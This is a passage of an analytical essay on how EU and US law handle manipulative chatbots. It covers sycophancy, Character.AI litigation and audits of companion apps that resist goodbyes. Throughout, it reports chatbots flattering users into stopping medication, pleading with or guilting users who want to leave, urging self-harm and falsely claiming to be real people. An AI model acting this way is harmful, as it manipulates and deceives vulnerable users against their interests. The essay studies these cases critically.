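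The technique must have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behaviour, so either is enough. The guidelines give the example of a wellness chatbot that its provider built to encourage healthy habits. If the chatbot exploits users' weaknesses and gets some of them to exercise excessively without rest or water, and one has a heart attack, the ban can apply even though the provider did not intend this.

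The distortion must occur "by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The drafters took this language from the 2005 directive but dropped the requirement that the decision be transactional, so a decision to stop taking medicine now counts. A chatbot that tells a user her doctor's warning is exaggerated impairs her ability to make an informed decision. Impairment is harder to show if the chatbot only praises her courage, though praise from a source that seems knowledgeable may suggest that the decision is medically sound.

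The person must also take a decision that she "would not have otherwise taken". Someone who threw her tablets away before telling the model does not meet this condition. For people who were undecided, comparing two groups can help show whether the model affected their decisions. Suppose that 1,000 people tell a flattering model they are thinking of stopping a medicine, and 90 of them stop within a month. Another 1,000 similar people talk to a version that suggests asking a doctor first, and 60 stop. Flattery then accounts for about 30 decisions, although nobody can say which 30. The article refers to "a person or a group of persons", so a regulator could argue that the difference between the groups is enough to meet the condition.

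Finally, the technique must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Under the guidelines, significance depends on how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts or accumulates. If one in ten of the people who stop their medicine becomes ill enough to need hospital care, three people end up in hospital because of flattery for every thousand such conversations, which would surely count as significant harm. But most flattery fails this test. For example, a chatbot's praise may leave the author of a dull poem overconfident, which is not significant harm.

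A general tendency to flatter is therefore unlikely to break Article 5(1)(a), but a model that encourages ill people to abandon treatment might. A regulator may find Article 5(1)(b) easier to use because it does not contain the word "purposefully". It prohibits systems from exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, again with the objective or effect of distorting behaviour harmfully. A serious mental illness could count as a disability, although there would still be arguments over whether the system "exploits" it.

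### A claim under the new product liability rules

Public authorities enforce the bans on manipulation, so the new Product Liability Directive is more useful to an injured person. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and makes a maker liable for harm caused by a defective product, whatever the maker knew or intended. The old directive still governs earlier products, but a new model, or an update that substantially changes an existing one, can count as a new product.

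Suppose a company releases a chatbot in February 2027. A woman who takes lithium for bipolar disorder talks to it every evening for six weeks. It repeatedly tells her she no longer needs the drug. She stops taking it and is hospitalised with mania.

1. She has to show that the chatbot is a product. The directive expressly includes software, and its preamble mentions AI systems and software that people use over the internet. The preamble also excludes information, such as the content of an e-book.
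2. She needs the right kind of damage. Personal injury counts, including psychological harm that doctors recognise. Distress that no doctor would diagnose does not, so many people who feel that a chatbot misled them would have no claim.
3. She asks for evidence. Once her facts make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant material, within limits that protect trade secrets. Her chat logs and an independent test of the model might be enough to obtain the company's own sycophancy tests and its complaint records.
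4. She has to prove a defect, meaning that the chatbot lacked the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires.
5. She has to prove that the defect caused her illness.

The company's best reply at the first step may be to cite a 2021 Court of Justice ruling that bad advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A column in an Austrian newspaper had recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction. The woman on lithium would answer that her complaint is about how the software behaves with everyone, not about one wrong sentence. That distinction is reasonable, but the Court decided the newspaper case under the old directive and did not have to draw it.

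Three presumptions can help her with the fourth step. The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The first applies only if the company withholds evidence. If it instead hands over test results showing that the model endorses dangerous decisions, she may not need a presumption. The second might apply if the chatbot broke the AI Act's ban on manipulation, but courts would first have to treat that ban as a product safety rule. The third is little use to her, because a flattering model has not malfunctioned.

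Causation is harder to prove. If she proves the defect, the court presumes that it caused her damage, provided the damage is "typically consistent" with that defect, so much depends on how her lawyers describe the defect. Mania is a fairly typical result when a model encourages people to stop taking lithium, but not when it flatters them.

In technically complex cases, the court must also presume a defect or causation if she faces excessive difficulty in proving it and shows that it is likely. She may still struggle to show that causation is likely. In the earlier figures, 60 of the 90 people who stopped their medicine after talking to the flattering model would have stopped anyway, so without other evidence, the chance that flattery made the difference for any one of them is only one in three. Her logs could provide that evidence. If she wrote in the first week that she meant to ask her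 psychiatrist, and the chatbot talked her out of it, her case is much stronger than the average.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict this defence. The defence depends on what anyone could have known, so a company gains nothing by failing to investigate. It looks weak for sycophancy, which researchers had documented by 2023. It would be more plausible for a new behaviour that no test yet detects.

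Unlike plaintiffs in most American states, the claimant does not have to propose a safer alternative design. But the existence of a better chatbot does not by itself make this one defective.

### The Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed to replace the 2005 directive with a Digital Fairness Act, which would apply directly in every member state. The European Parliament and the national governments have yet to take positions, so the wording may change. The rules would take effect twelve months after the Act enters into force.

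The Act would keep the old tests for unfair practices and extend the ban on manipulative interfaces to every trader. Article 10 would bar traders from running an online interface in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. The words "likely to" mean that the authority could act on a probable effect without proving a purpose. If "interface" includes a chatbot's replies as well as the window around them, the ban would cover most of the chatbots that fall outside Article 25 of the Digital Services Act.

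An annex would ban ten dark patterns outright, and the Commission could add more without new legislation. According to Punto Informatico, the list in the draft that leaked beforehand included presenting a refusal as the wrong choice, constantly pressing people to change a decision, and sending notifications that falsely suggest someone has contacted the user. The maker of a companion app that pleads with departing users, or messages them as though a friend were waiting, would have to consider all three.

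Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that the proposed Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act, a September 2026 proposal on children's safety online, are the first to use "addictive design" in the operative text of EU legislation. The Digital Fairness Act's main provision on such design is Article 17, which Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, paraphrases as requiring services to let users switch off features that are "designed, or reasonably foreseen" to encourage compulsive use. These features include autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks and certain AI interactions. As in the AI Act, either purpose or foreseeable effect is enough for the rule to apply.

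Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that an off switch leaves the work to users, and aptly compares it to cookie banners, which most people click away without reading. The Commission considered requiring these features to be off by default but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, reports that among consultation respondents who supported EU action on addictive design, 58 per cent preferred an opt-in. However, people who answer a consultation and already favour regulation are not a representative sample.

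A chatbot company can easily add a switch for follow-up offers or reminder messages. But a setting labelled "less agreeable" may only partly remove sycophancy, because training has spread that tendency through the whole model.

The proposal would also change the list of what makes a consumer vulnerable, replacing infirmity with disability and adding personal misfortunes or situations "of such gravity" that they impair the consumer's judgment. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that circumstances can make anyone vulnerable. But the words "of such gravity" could still exclude ordinary loneliness, the condition most likely to be found among users of companion chatbots.

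The KIDS Act is more directly relevant. Article 14 would require providers of companion and general chatbots accessible to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". It would also stop a chatbot from using what a child said in earlier conversations, except for safety. In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) observes that dependency may develop over months of replies that are each harmless. Roeingh also notes that the article does not expressly address model training, although training can produce agreeable and apparently affectionate behaviour. That omission may matter less because the article covers "system behaviors", so a provider would have to deal with a behaviour that leads to dependency however the model acquired it. The gradual development of dependency is a more serious problem, because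 a provider has to assess the risk before release, when nobody has yet used the chatbot for months.

### Honest persuasion and unforeseeable harm

Businesses understandably complain that a law that covers effects may punish a company for being persuasive, or for harm that nobody could have predicted.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a think tank, calls "addictive design" a made-up category. It argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction, and that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could cover books and television. The last objection is the strongest. An authority can measure lost sleep or failed attempts to stop without a diagnosis, but it needs a standard for "excessive", and hours of use alone will not provide one. The user's own intention would be a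 better measure. It would distinguish someone who opens an app for ten minutes and regrets staying for ninety from someone who happily reads a novel until two in the morning.

Persuasion alone does not usually break these laws. A chatbot that convinces a smoker to stop by giving him accurate evidence has a large effect on his behaviour, but it improves his ability to make an informed decision. The AI Act's preamble also says that common and lawful commercial practices, such as advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The difficult cases are replies that sound sincere and also benefit the company. A companion chatbot that says it enjoyed the conversation may comfort a lonely person and also bring her back the next day. A regulator would need evidence of how such replies affect users over time, and at present that evidence will often be limited.

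Although these rules look at effect, most limit liability to harm a company could have anticipated. The 2005 directive protects especially vulnerable groups only if the trader could reasonably have foreseen the effect on them. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to address foreseeable risks. The AI Act's preamble allows for outside factors that a provider could not foresee or control, and the new product liability rules excuse defects that nobody could have discovered. In practice, much of this law is closer to negligence than to strict liability. The main exception is the rule on misleading statements, but it is fair to expect a company to correct false information it gives customers about its own service.

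The best argument for looking at effects is that manipulation can now happen without anyone intending it. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue in *Digital Fairness Act* that manipulative patterns follow predictably from business models that depend on engagement. If automated tests or feedback training select the behaviour, a rule that required intent would miss much of the harm. It would also favour companies that deliberately avoided examining what they had built.

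The UPC ruling suggests a sensible compromise, in which a practice's effect determines whether a company has to stop it, and the company's state of mind helps determine the size of the fine. A developer would have to fix a flattering model even if the flattery came as a surprise, but would face a larger fine if it had measured the flattery and released the model anyway. To tell these cases apart, a European authority would need the same test results and internal messages that American plaintiffs spend years trying to obtain.

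## Character.AI: whether a chatbot's replies count as product design

K.G.M.'s lawyers could blame autoplay without objecting to any video, because other people made the videos. A chatbot's replies come from the company's own model, so the feature is much harder to separate from the content. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida had to decide whether a mother could sue over a chatbot under product liability law.

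### The case Megan Garcia brought

On the Character.AI app, people talk to chatbots that play fictional people, celebrities or characters that users have invented. Megan Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, in October 2024 over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. Judge Anne Conway summarised the allegations in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), a ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. The defendants had asked her to dismiss the case before the evidence was tested, so she had to treat the allegations as true.

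Sewell was 14 when he downloaded the app in April 2023. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were sexual. Within a couple of months he had become withdrawn and left his basketball team. He wrote in a journal that he felt he had fallen in love with the character Daenerys and could not go a day without her. A therapist, who did not know about the app, diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and told the Daenerys character that he could come home to her right now. The character asked him to, and moments later he died by suicide.

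Garcia also sued Google and the two founders of Character Technologies, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. The founders had developed a conversational model called LaMDA at Google, which refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left and started Character Technologies. Google later supplied it with computing power and, in a $2.7 billion deal in August 2024, licensed its model and rehired both men.

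Conway allowed all but one of the claims to continue. The main ones required very different states of mind:

| Claim | State of mind required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | None | Continued, for defects in the app |
| Negligence | Failure to guard against a foreseeable risk | Continued |
| Deceptive and unfair trade practices | None | Continued |
| Aiding and abetting, against Google | Actual knowledge | Continued |
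| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Intent or recklessness | Dismissed |

Conway rejected the emotional distress claim without deciding whether the company had been reckless. She wrote that such a claim typically requires offensive physical contact, and that the conduct must be directed at the plaintiff or happen in her presence.

The claim against Google required the most proof of knowledge, and circumstantial evidence was enough for it to proceed. Garcia alleged that Google's employees had researched the dangers of its models, including LaMDA. Conway thought that, if so, Google could plausibly have known that Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. Google has said it played no part in developing Character Technologies' products.

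### What the judge held

Courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products. For example, they have refused to hold video game makers strictly liable when a player commits violence. But a Florida trial court treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product after a driver, allegedly distracted by the app, hit someone. That claim concerned the app itself, not any idea it conveyed.

Conway applied the same distinction, holding that Character.AI is a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app", but not where they arise from ideas or expressions in the app. She classed the sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide as content. She classed four other complaints as design: the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, the characters' human mannerisms and users' inability to exclude indecent material.

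The judge then reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. This is the weakest step in the ruling. A harmful book also exists only because somebody printed it, but that doesn't make the printing defective. Garcia would eventually have had to show what a better design would have changed.

On free speech, the company argued that its users have a First Amendment right to receive what the characters say. Conway agreed that it could raise its users' rights, much as an earlier court had let a beer seller argue on behalf of young men who wanted to buy beer. But it first had to show that the output was speech. It had compared its characters to those in video games without explaining, in her words, "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of system behind most chatbots.)

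Conway thought that speech has to express something. She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's question in Moody v. NetChoice about whether any human being makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners let a language model decide which posts are hateful. Conway was "not prepared to hold" that Character.AI's output was speech "at this stage".

The judge left open whether the chatbot's replies are speech, and the company could have raised the question again with better arguments and more evidence. Many people have read more into her decision. Courthouse News reported her as saying that the company's language models "are not speech", and the law firm Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) makes a similar claim in its title.

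Judge Conway did not find the app defective either. In the Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), Garcia's co-counsel described whether the model is a defective product as the core issue, still to be decided. Conway only gave Garcia time to gather evidence on whether the court had authority over the founders, who could then challenge it again. The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* overstates this ruling when it credits her with having "pierced the corporate veil" to reach them.

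### Three features and the line between app and content

Endless scrolling works the same way whatever the posts say, but a chatbot's tendency to declare love exists only in the words it produces. Although a single declaration looks like content, a tendency that training has produced across millions of conversations, and that retraining could reduce, looks more like design. But a newspaper's political slant is also a tendency across thousands of articles, and the First Amendment protects it.

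The alleged defects can usefully be sorted by whether the company could have fixed each one without changing anything a character says.

Character.AI could certainly have checked users' ages, so the lack of an age check is a defect in the app. The problem is causation, because the app was rated for ages twelve and over until August 2024, and Sewell, who was 14, would have passed even a perfect age check. Garcia would also have had to show that a careful company would have excluded 14-year-olds or given them a safer version. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025.

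The failure to respond to talk of self-harm is partly a matter of design, though the character's own reply is closer to content. Software can detect such talk and show a helpline number without changing the reply. On the day Garcia sued, Character Technologies announced a pop-up of this kind, which suggests it was feasible.

The distinction also matters in the case of Juliana Peralta, who was 13 when she died by suicide in November 2023. According to a *60 Minutes* report that Kentucky cites in its lawsuit, she had mentioned her intention 55 times, and the app never alerted her parents or sought help. A lawyer can challenge that failure without objecting to any idea that a character expressed.

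The human-like persona is the hardest feature to classify as design or content. The moving dots that appear while a character "types" are part of the app, but the character's stutters, "Uhm" and declarations of love are in the text. Conway counted the mannerisms as design. The company could fairly reply that a novelist may also give a character a stammer. Sycophancy is hard to classify for the same reason, because a company cannot remove flattery without changing what the chatbot says.

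Garcia also alleged that many characters insisted they were real people when asked. That is a false statement of fact, so it fits a deception claim better than a product claim. Conway let the deception claim continue because Garcia alleged that Sewell had believed the characters were real. But a chatbot playing Daenerys may say she is real just because it is staying in character, so the reply is weak evidence that anyone at the company wanted to fool him. The company's help page described the characters as "good at pretending to be real", which shows that the company wanted realism but also that it told readers of the page that the characters were pretending.

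### The case for the defence

Character Technologies argued that it provides a service, and courts disagree about whether online platforms are products. Judge Kuhl had held in the Los Angeles cases that social media platforms are not products, while a federal judge in California allowed product claims over particular features. A company that runs a model on its own computers and adjusts it continually can reasonably argue that it isn't selling a product, though negligence law would still apply to the company.

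Character.AI's speech defence had considerable support from earlier cases. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes "a mountain of case-law precedent" for dismissing negligence and product claims over media content. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free-speech organisation FIRE, calls Judge Conway's analysis cursory. The digital rights group EFF argues that a chatbot's output can reflect the expressive choices of its creators and users. If that output had no protection, governments could potentially ban chatbots that criticise them.

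EFF's point is a good reason not to exclude all chatbot output from the First Amendment, but it does not show that every reply should be immune from liability. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* sets out Garcia's narrower argument that words are speech only if a human intended to communicate a message. Her lawyers cited an old appeals decision about a talking cat named Blackie, which had no free-speech rights. The company's lawyers called the comparison misplaced, and it does little to answer their claim about the rights of human listeners.

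Causation would have been difficult to prove at trial. Suicide usually has several causes, and a teenager may turn to a companion chatbot because he is already unwell. Florida law does not ordinarily make people responsible for preventing another person's suicide unless they have taken custody or control of that person. Conway accepted that nobody at the company had custody of Sewell, but she found that the defendants had a duty because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk they could control.

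The last exchange is also ambiguous. A model continuing a love story may well ask an absent lover to come home whether or not its developers cared about the user's safety, so the reply is very weak evidence of what they wanted. It is better evidence of a missing safeguard, because Sewell had talked about suicide in earlier conversations, and a system that took account of them might have recognised that coming "home" could mean dying.

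The company could also point to the disclaimer on its chats that the characters were not real. Under Florida law, a plaintiff who did not read a warning generally cannot blame the injury on an inadequate one. The defendants argued that Garcia had not claimed to read software warnings or restrict her son's use of technology. Conway answered that she did not have to claim this so early in the case. A jury might still have doubted that a better warning would have changed anything, or it might have found the disclaimer unconvincing because the characters contradicted it.

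Horwitz (2026) reports in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* that Character Technologies and Google settled with Garcia in January 2026, before a jury had considered any of this. Conway's order remains an early ruling by one trial judge, which other courts are free to reject. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, had warned that such preliminary victories may give plaintiffs "false hope".

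### Kentucky's consumer-law version

Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its founders on 8 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls it the first chatbot harm case by a state. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026) retells the stories of Sewell and Juliana but makes no product liability claim. Its five counts concern unfair and deceptive practices, children's data, privacy and unjust enrichment, so the state doesn't need to prove that a chatbot is a product or that it caused a particular death.

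To support its deception claim, Kentucky compares the company's promises with its chatbots' behaviour. In early 2024 the company's website said that its product "should never produce responses that are likely to harm users or others". Kentucky offers harmful conversations as evidence that such assurances were misleading, so it can use the replies without proving why the model produced them. The company might answer that "should" expressed a goal rather than a guarantee.

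The state also argues that Section 230 does not protect the company, because the harmful replies are the defendants' "own language outputs". But the more firmly Kentucky attributes the replies to the company, the more they look like the company's speech, which the First Amendment might protect. If the company claimed the replies as its own expression, it would find it harder to argue that they are somebody else's content.

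The defendants' knowledge matters most for the civil penalty of up to $2,000, which applies only to wilful violations. Kentucky can seek an order stopping an unlawful practice without proving that it was wilful. In different places, the Attorney General alleges that the defendants "knew or should have known" of the dangers, that they had actual knowledge, and that they wilfully disregarded foreseeable harm. These are three different standards, and the evidence supports some better than others.

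Much of the evidence dates from before the launch. The founders knew that Google had declined to release LaMDA, and Kentucky says they released Character.AI before completing safety work they had endorsed in a February 2022 paper. The state also alleges that Shazeer publicly acknowledged that Google considered the technology "too dangerous to release". In the interview it quotes, he made the milder statement that large companies worry about products that "can say anything" and weigh the risk against what they might gain. He also said he wanted to launch "as fast as we can". His remarks suggest that he knew of a general risk and accepted it, but the large companies he described may have been worried mainly about embarrassment.

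Later reports to the company are better evidence because they describe actual harm. Horwitz reports that Kentucky's unredacted complaint, released in October 2026, cites a March 2025 e-mail to the company's help centre about a chatbot that had mocked a user's mental illness and urged suicide. The company had already tightened its safeguards twice, in October and December 2024. Kentucky treats the e-mail as proof that those changes did not work. The company could respond that repeated attempts to reduce harm are hard to reconcile with wilful disregard. Evidence of how often such replies occurred, and who at the company saw them, would help to settle the point.

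The filing also describes chatbots that encouraged users to starve or cut themselves, but the circumstances of those conversations are unclear. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, could not reproduce the behaviour. This is weak evidence of how the chatbots behaved in 2025, because the company had since added safety measures.

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, five days after Kentucky's unredacted filing. According to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*, the company had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs. It said in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would close the platform if no suitable buyer appeared.

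Forty attorneys general then asked for protections for children and consumers in any sale. They pointed out that the company's limits on minors were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Bankruptcy does not usually stop a state from pursuing a consumer protection case, but it makes any penalty against the company harder to collect, so the claims against the founders may matter more. In early December, Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) found no court ruling on Kentucky's allegations.

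## Companion apps that resist goodbyes

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six companion apps, including Character.AI, respond when a user says goodbye. A farewell is a good place to look for an engagement hook because the user has just said she wants to leave, whereas it is hard to know whether someone watching a fourth video meant to. If a user types that she is logging off and is still there two minutes later, the app's reply probably had something to do with it.

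The researchers searched three sets of chatbot conversations and found that users said goodbye in 11 to 23 per cent of them, and in more than half of the longest ones. A company that wanted to intervene as people left would therefore get the clearest signal from its most engaged users.

### Two hundred goodbyes per app

In the audit, OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four messages with a companion, then sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers read the replies and decided which were emotionally manipulative.

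| App | Manipulative replies | Showed advertisements | Sold premium extras |
|---|---:|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No | Yes |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No | Yes |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No | No |

The average for the first five apps is 37.4 per cent. The paper's abstract gives this figure as if it covered all 1,200 farewells, but the figure excludes Flourish. With Flourish included, the average is 31 per cent.

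In about a third of the manipulative replies, the companion suggested that the user was leaving too soon. In a fifth, it implied that her departure would hurt it, and in a fifth, it pressed her to answer a question. In other replies, it hinted at something she would miss (16 per cent), described holding her back (13 per cent) or carried on as though she had not said goodbye (3 per cent). Some replies used more than one tactic.

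The two readers almost always agreed, but this is less reassuring because they had drawn up the categories together after looking at the replies. Someone else might regard "You're leaving already?" as ordinary politeness.

The audit is also weak evidence of what the companies wanted. De Freitas and his co-authors write that some apps "actively exploit" farewells, but they list as an open question whether the behaviour comes from optimisation, developers' instructions or a side effect of training. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, they talked to popular characters, and a possessive vampire who begs a user not to leave may, like the Daenerys chatbot, just be acting in character. The business model isn't clear evidence of intent either, since Chai showed advertisements and Replika did not, yet Replika's rate was more than twice as high.

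Four messages are also too few to show how companions behave in longer relationships. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Most of them shared parts of their chat histories. The companions coaxed them to keep talking and claimed to need their care, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. Chen and Hiniker conclude that these systems are "designed to hold onto users tightly", which they connect with the companies' need for profit. The chat histories are good evidence that such things happen, but interviews with 16 volunteers cannot establish how often, and the transcripts do not show what the developers intended.

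### Curiosity, anger and politeness

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work in an experiment with 1,161 American adults. Each person talked for 15 minutes to a companion called Jessie, then had to send a farewell. Jessie replied with one of six randomly assigned messages, five of them modelled on the audit. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

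In a separate experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges and imagined that it came from an app they used. They rated on a 100-point scale whether they would stop using the app and whether the company deserved to be sued. The first two columns of figures below come from the live chats and the other two from this experiment.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Would stop using the app | Company deserves to be sued |
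|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.23 | 46 | 17 |
| Hint of one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 | 17 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 | 37 |
| Pressure to answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 | 20 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 48 | 16 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.93 | 70 | 31 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral reply did. The paper's headline figure, an increase of "up to 14×", refers to the messages people sent after the hint. They sent an average of 3.60, compared with 0.23 after the neutral reply, which is a ratio of nearly 16. Either multiple makes the effect sound larger than it was, because people who got the neutral reply sent almost nothing. The most effective tactic kept people 82 seconds longer than the neutral reply, and the plea kept them 26 seconds longer.

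Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint. Anger helped to explain the extra messages and words but not the extra time, presumably because people typed a quick retort and left. Enjoyment did not explain the extra use in any condition, and neither did guilt, even after the replies that seemed written to cause it. These findings are less secure than the finding that the replies prolonged use, because they rely on what people said afterwards about their feelings, and the researchers did not assign those feelings at random.

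The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In three-quarters of them, the user repeated that they were leaving. Among users who had received the plea, 54 per cent answered politely and 21 per cent objected. One user wrote that the chatbot was about to stop existing, adding "lol". Politeness may explain much of the continued conversation that the companies' critics attribute to guilt.

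Knowing the companion for longer might change that, but there is little evidence so far. In another experiment, the hint worked about as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. The researchers did not test the plea this way, and ten minutes is a small difference compared with a year of talking to the same companion.

The results on legal liability call for caution. The researchers asked two questions about it but analysed them separately because the answers were so inconsistent (a reliability of 0.28, when 0.7 is a common minimum). On the second question, whether the company should be liable, the neutral reply scored 58 out of 100 and the plea scored 76. The high score for the neutral reply suggests that many people were expressing a general suspicion of such companies.

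These ratings are better evidence of what users will complain about than of what is illegal. The plea and the grabbed arm annoyed people, while the hint kept them longest and made them no more likely to want to quit or sue. The milder sign-up pages that Luguri and Strahilevitz tested also worked without provoking much annoyance. A regulator who waits for complaints will therefore find the clumsy tactics first.

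### Flourish as an alternative design

Flourish, the app with no manipulative replies in 200, is a wellness companion. Its true rate of such replies is probably below about 1.5 per cent. It shows that a company can build a conversational companion that lets people leave without manipulating them.

Flourish is less clearly a reasonable alternative design for PolyBuzz. It is a wellness coach made by a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and it sold no extras at the time. PolyBuzz is a role-playing app with millions of characters, and some customers presumably want a jealous one. American courts do not let juries condemn a whole category of product, so if a plaintiff offers Flourish as the safer design, a court may decide that it is a different kind of product.

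Chai is a better comparison because, like PolyBuzz, it is a commercial app with many characters. It produced manipulative farewells less than a quarter as often. An even better comparison would be the same character with one added rule, that it lets the user go once she says goodbye. A developer could put this rule in the model's instructions or have a second program check the reply. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025) describes a test of a supervisory system roughly like this second program. The test used 100 prompts, 18 of them about manipulative engagement, but each covered only a single exchange. In a longer conversation in *CompanionSafe* (2026), a set of safety tests for AI companions, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite respected a user's stated wish to leave.

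The change would reduce use of the app and perhaps the company's income, but people would lose very little if they weren't enjoying the extra time.

### How far to trust a benchmark

Two people can read 1,200 replies, but testing dozens of models usually requires another model as the judge. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts in six categories, one of them called "user retention", and used three other systems to judge each answer.

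The user-retention prompts come from lonely or distressed people who ask for friendship, such as a user who wants to talk to "someone nice everyday", and do not involve goodbyes. The judge decides whether the answer tries to foster a sense of friendship that could lead to more use. A warm reply can therefore count even if it would not keep the person talking.

The measured rate of user retention depends heavily on which model judges the answers. The average across the tested models was 49 per cent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge, 73 per cent with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 77 per cent with GPT-4o. Three people also labelled 1,680 examples. On user retention, the judges' agreement with them had a Cohen's kappa of 0.62 to 0.72, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That is respectable for a subjective label, but a court should not accept on this basis that a model "manipulates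 users 77 per cent of the time". The order of the models is more reliable, since all three judges put Llama 3 70B highest and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowest.

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, object that DarkBench lacks a formal definition of a dark pattern and relies on a model's judgment, even though it matters whether users notice the pattern and how they interpret it. DarkBench also omits confirmshaming, the practice of making people feel bad about declining, partly because Kran and colleagues thought chatbots rarely did anything like it. Five months later, the farewell audit found something very similar in the most popular companion apps. DarkBench could easily have missed this because it tested models without the characters and instructions that companion companies add.

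The models DarkBench covered are now old. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 newer ones, including several from September 2026, on 969 opening messages taken or adapted from ones that real users had sent to ChatGPT. They checked the answers for nine faults, including flattery, failing to say that the user is talking to an AI, and the engagement hook, which they limit to tactics that go beyond what the user asked for.

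Across all nine faults, the violation rate of xAI's Grok models fell in 19 months from 67.3 per cent for Grok-3, the worst result, to 13.8 per cent for Grok-4.7, the best. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus models barely changed between February and September 2026, ending at 28.6 per cent, and the open-weight DeepSeek and Qwen models stayed at around 60 per cent. The choice of judge made little difference to the ranking. The researchers had selected messages likely to provoke these faults, so the percentages do not describe everyday use, and they combine hooks with other faults. But such a large fall at one company is good evidence that developers can reduce such behaviour if they try.

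### Thirty-seven patterns and no designer

A broader list comes from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation. In *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) reviewed hundreds of existing lists of dark patterns, kept 37 patterns that could apply to chatbots, and sorted them into five groups: exploiting data and memory, misleading information, prolonging engagement, false emotional connection, and pressure to spend money.

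The paper illustrates many of its 37 possible patterns with real products but found no evidence of companies using some of the others, such as timing advertisements for moments when a user is vulnerable. Its examples of engagement hooks include Replika's rewards for daily logins and ChatGPT's tendency to end answers with a teaser about what it could reveal next. It also criticises ChatGPT's reminder to take a break, which showed "Keep chatting" on a large black button and the option to leave, "This was helpful", in small, plain text. Like the Amazon Prime pages, the reminder had a layout that someone had to design.

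However, a chatbot can plead with users to stay even if nobody wrote the plea. Joshi and her co-authors accept that dark patterns may emerge from a model's behaviour without any designer intending to deceive, but they add that differences between platforms suggest design choices are often the underlying cause. The farewell audit supports them, since rates from zero to 59 per cent are hard to explain if all language models naturally resist goodbyes. But a company might make those choices for other reasons. It might choose a model because it is cheap, or let users write characters because that is popular, and get the pleading as a by-product.

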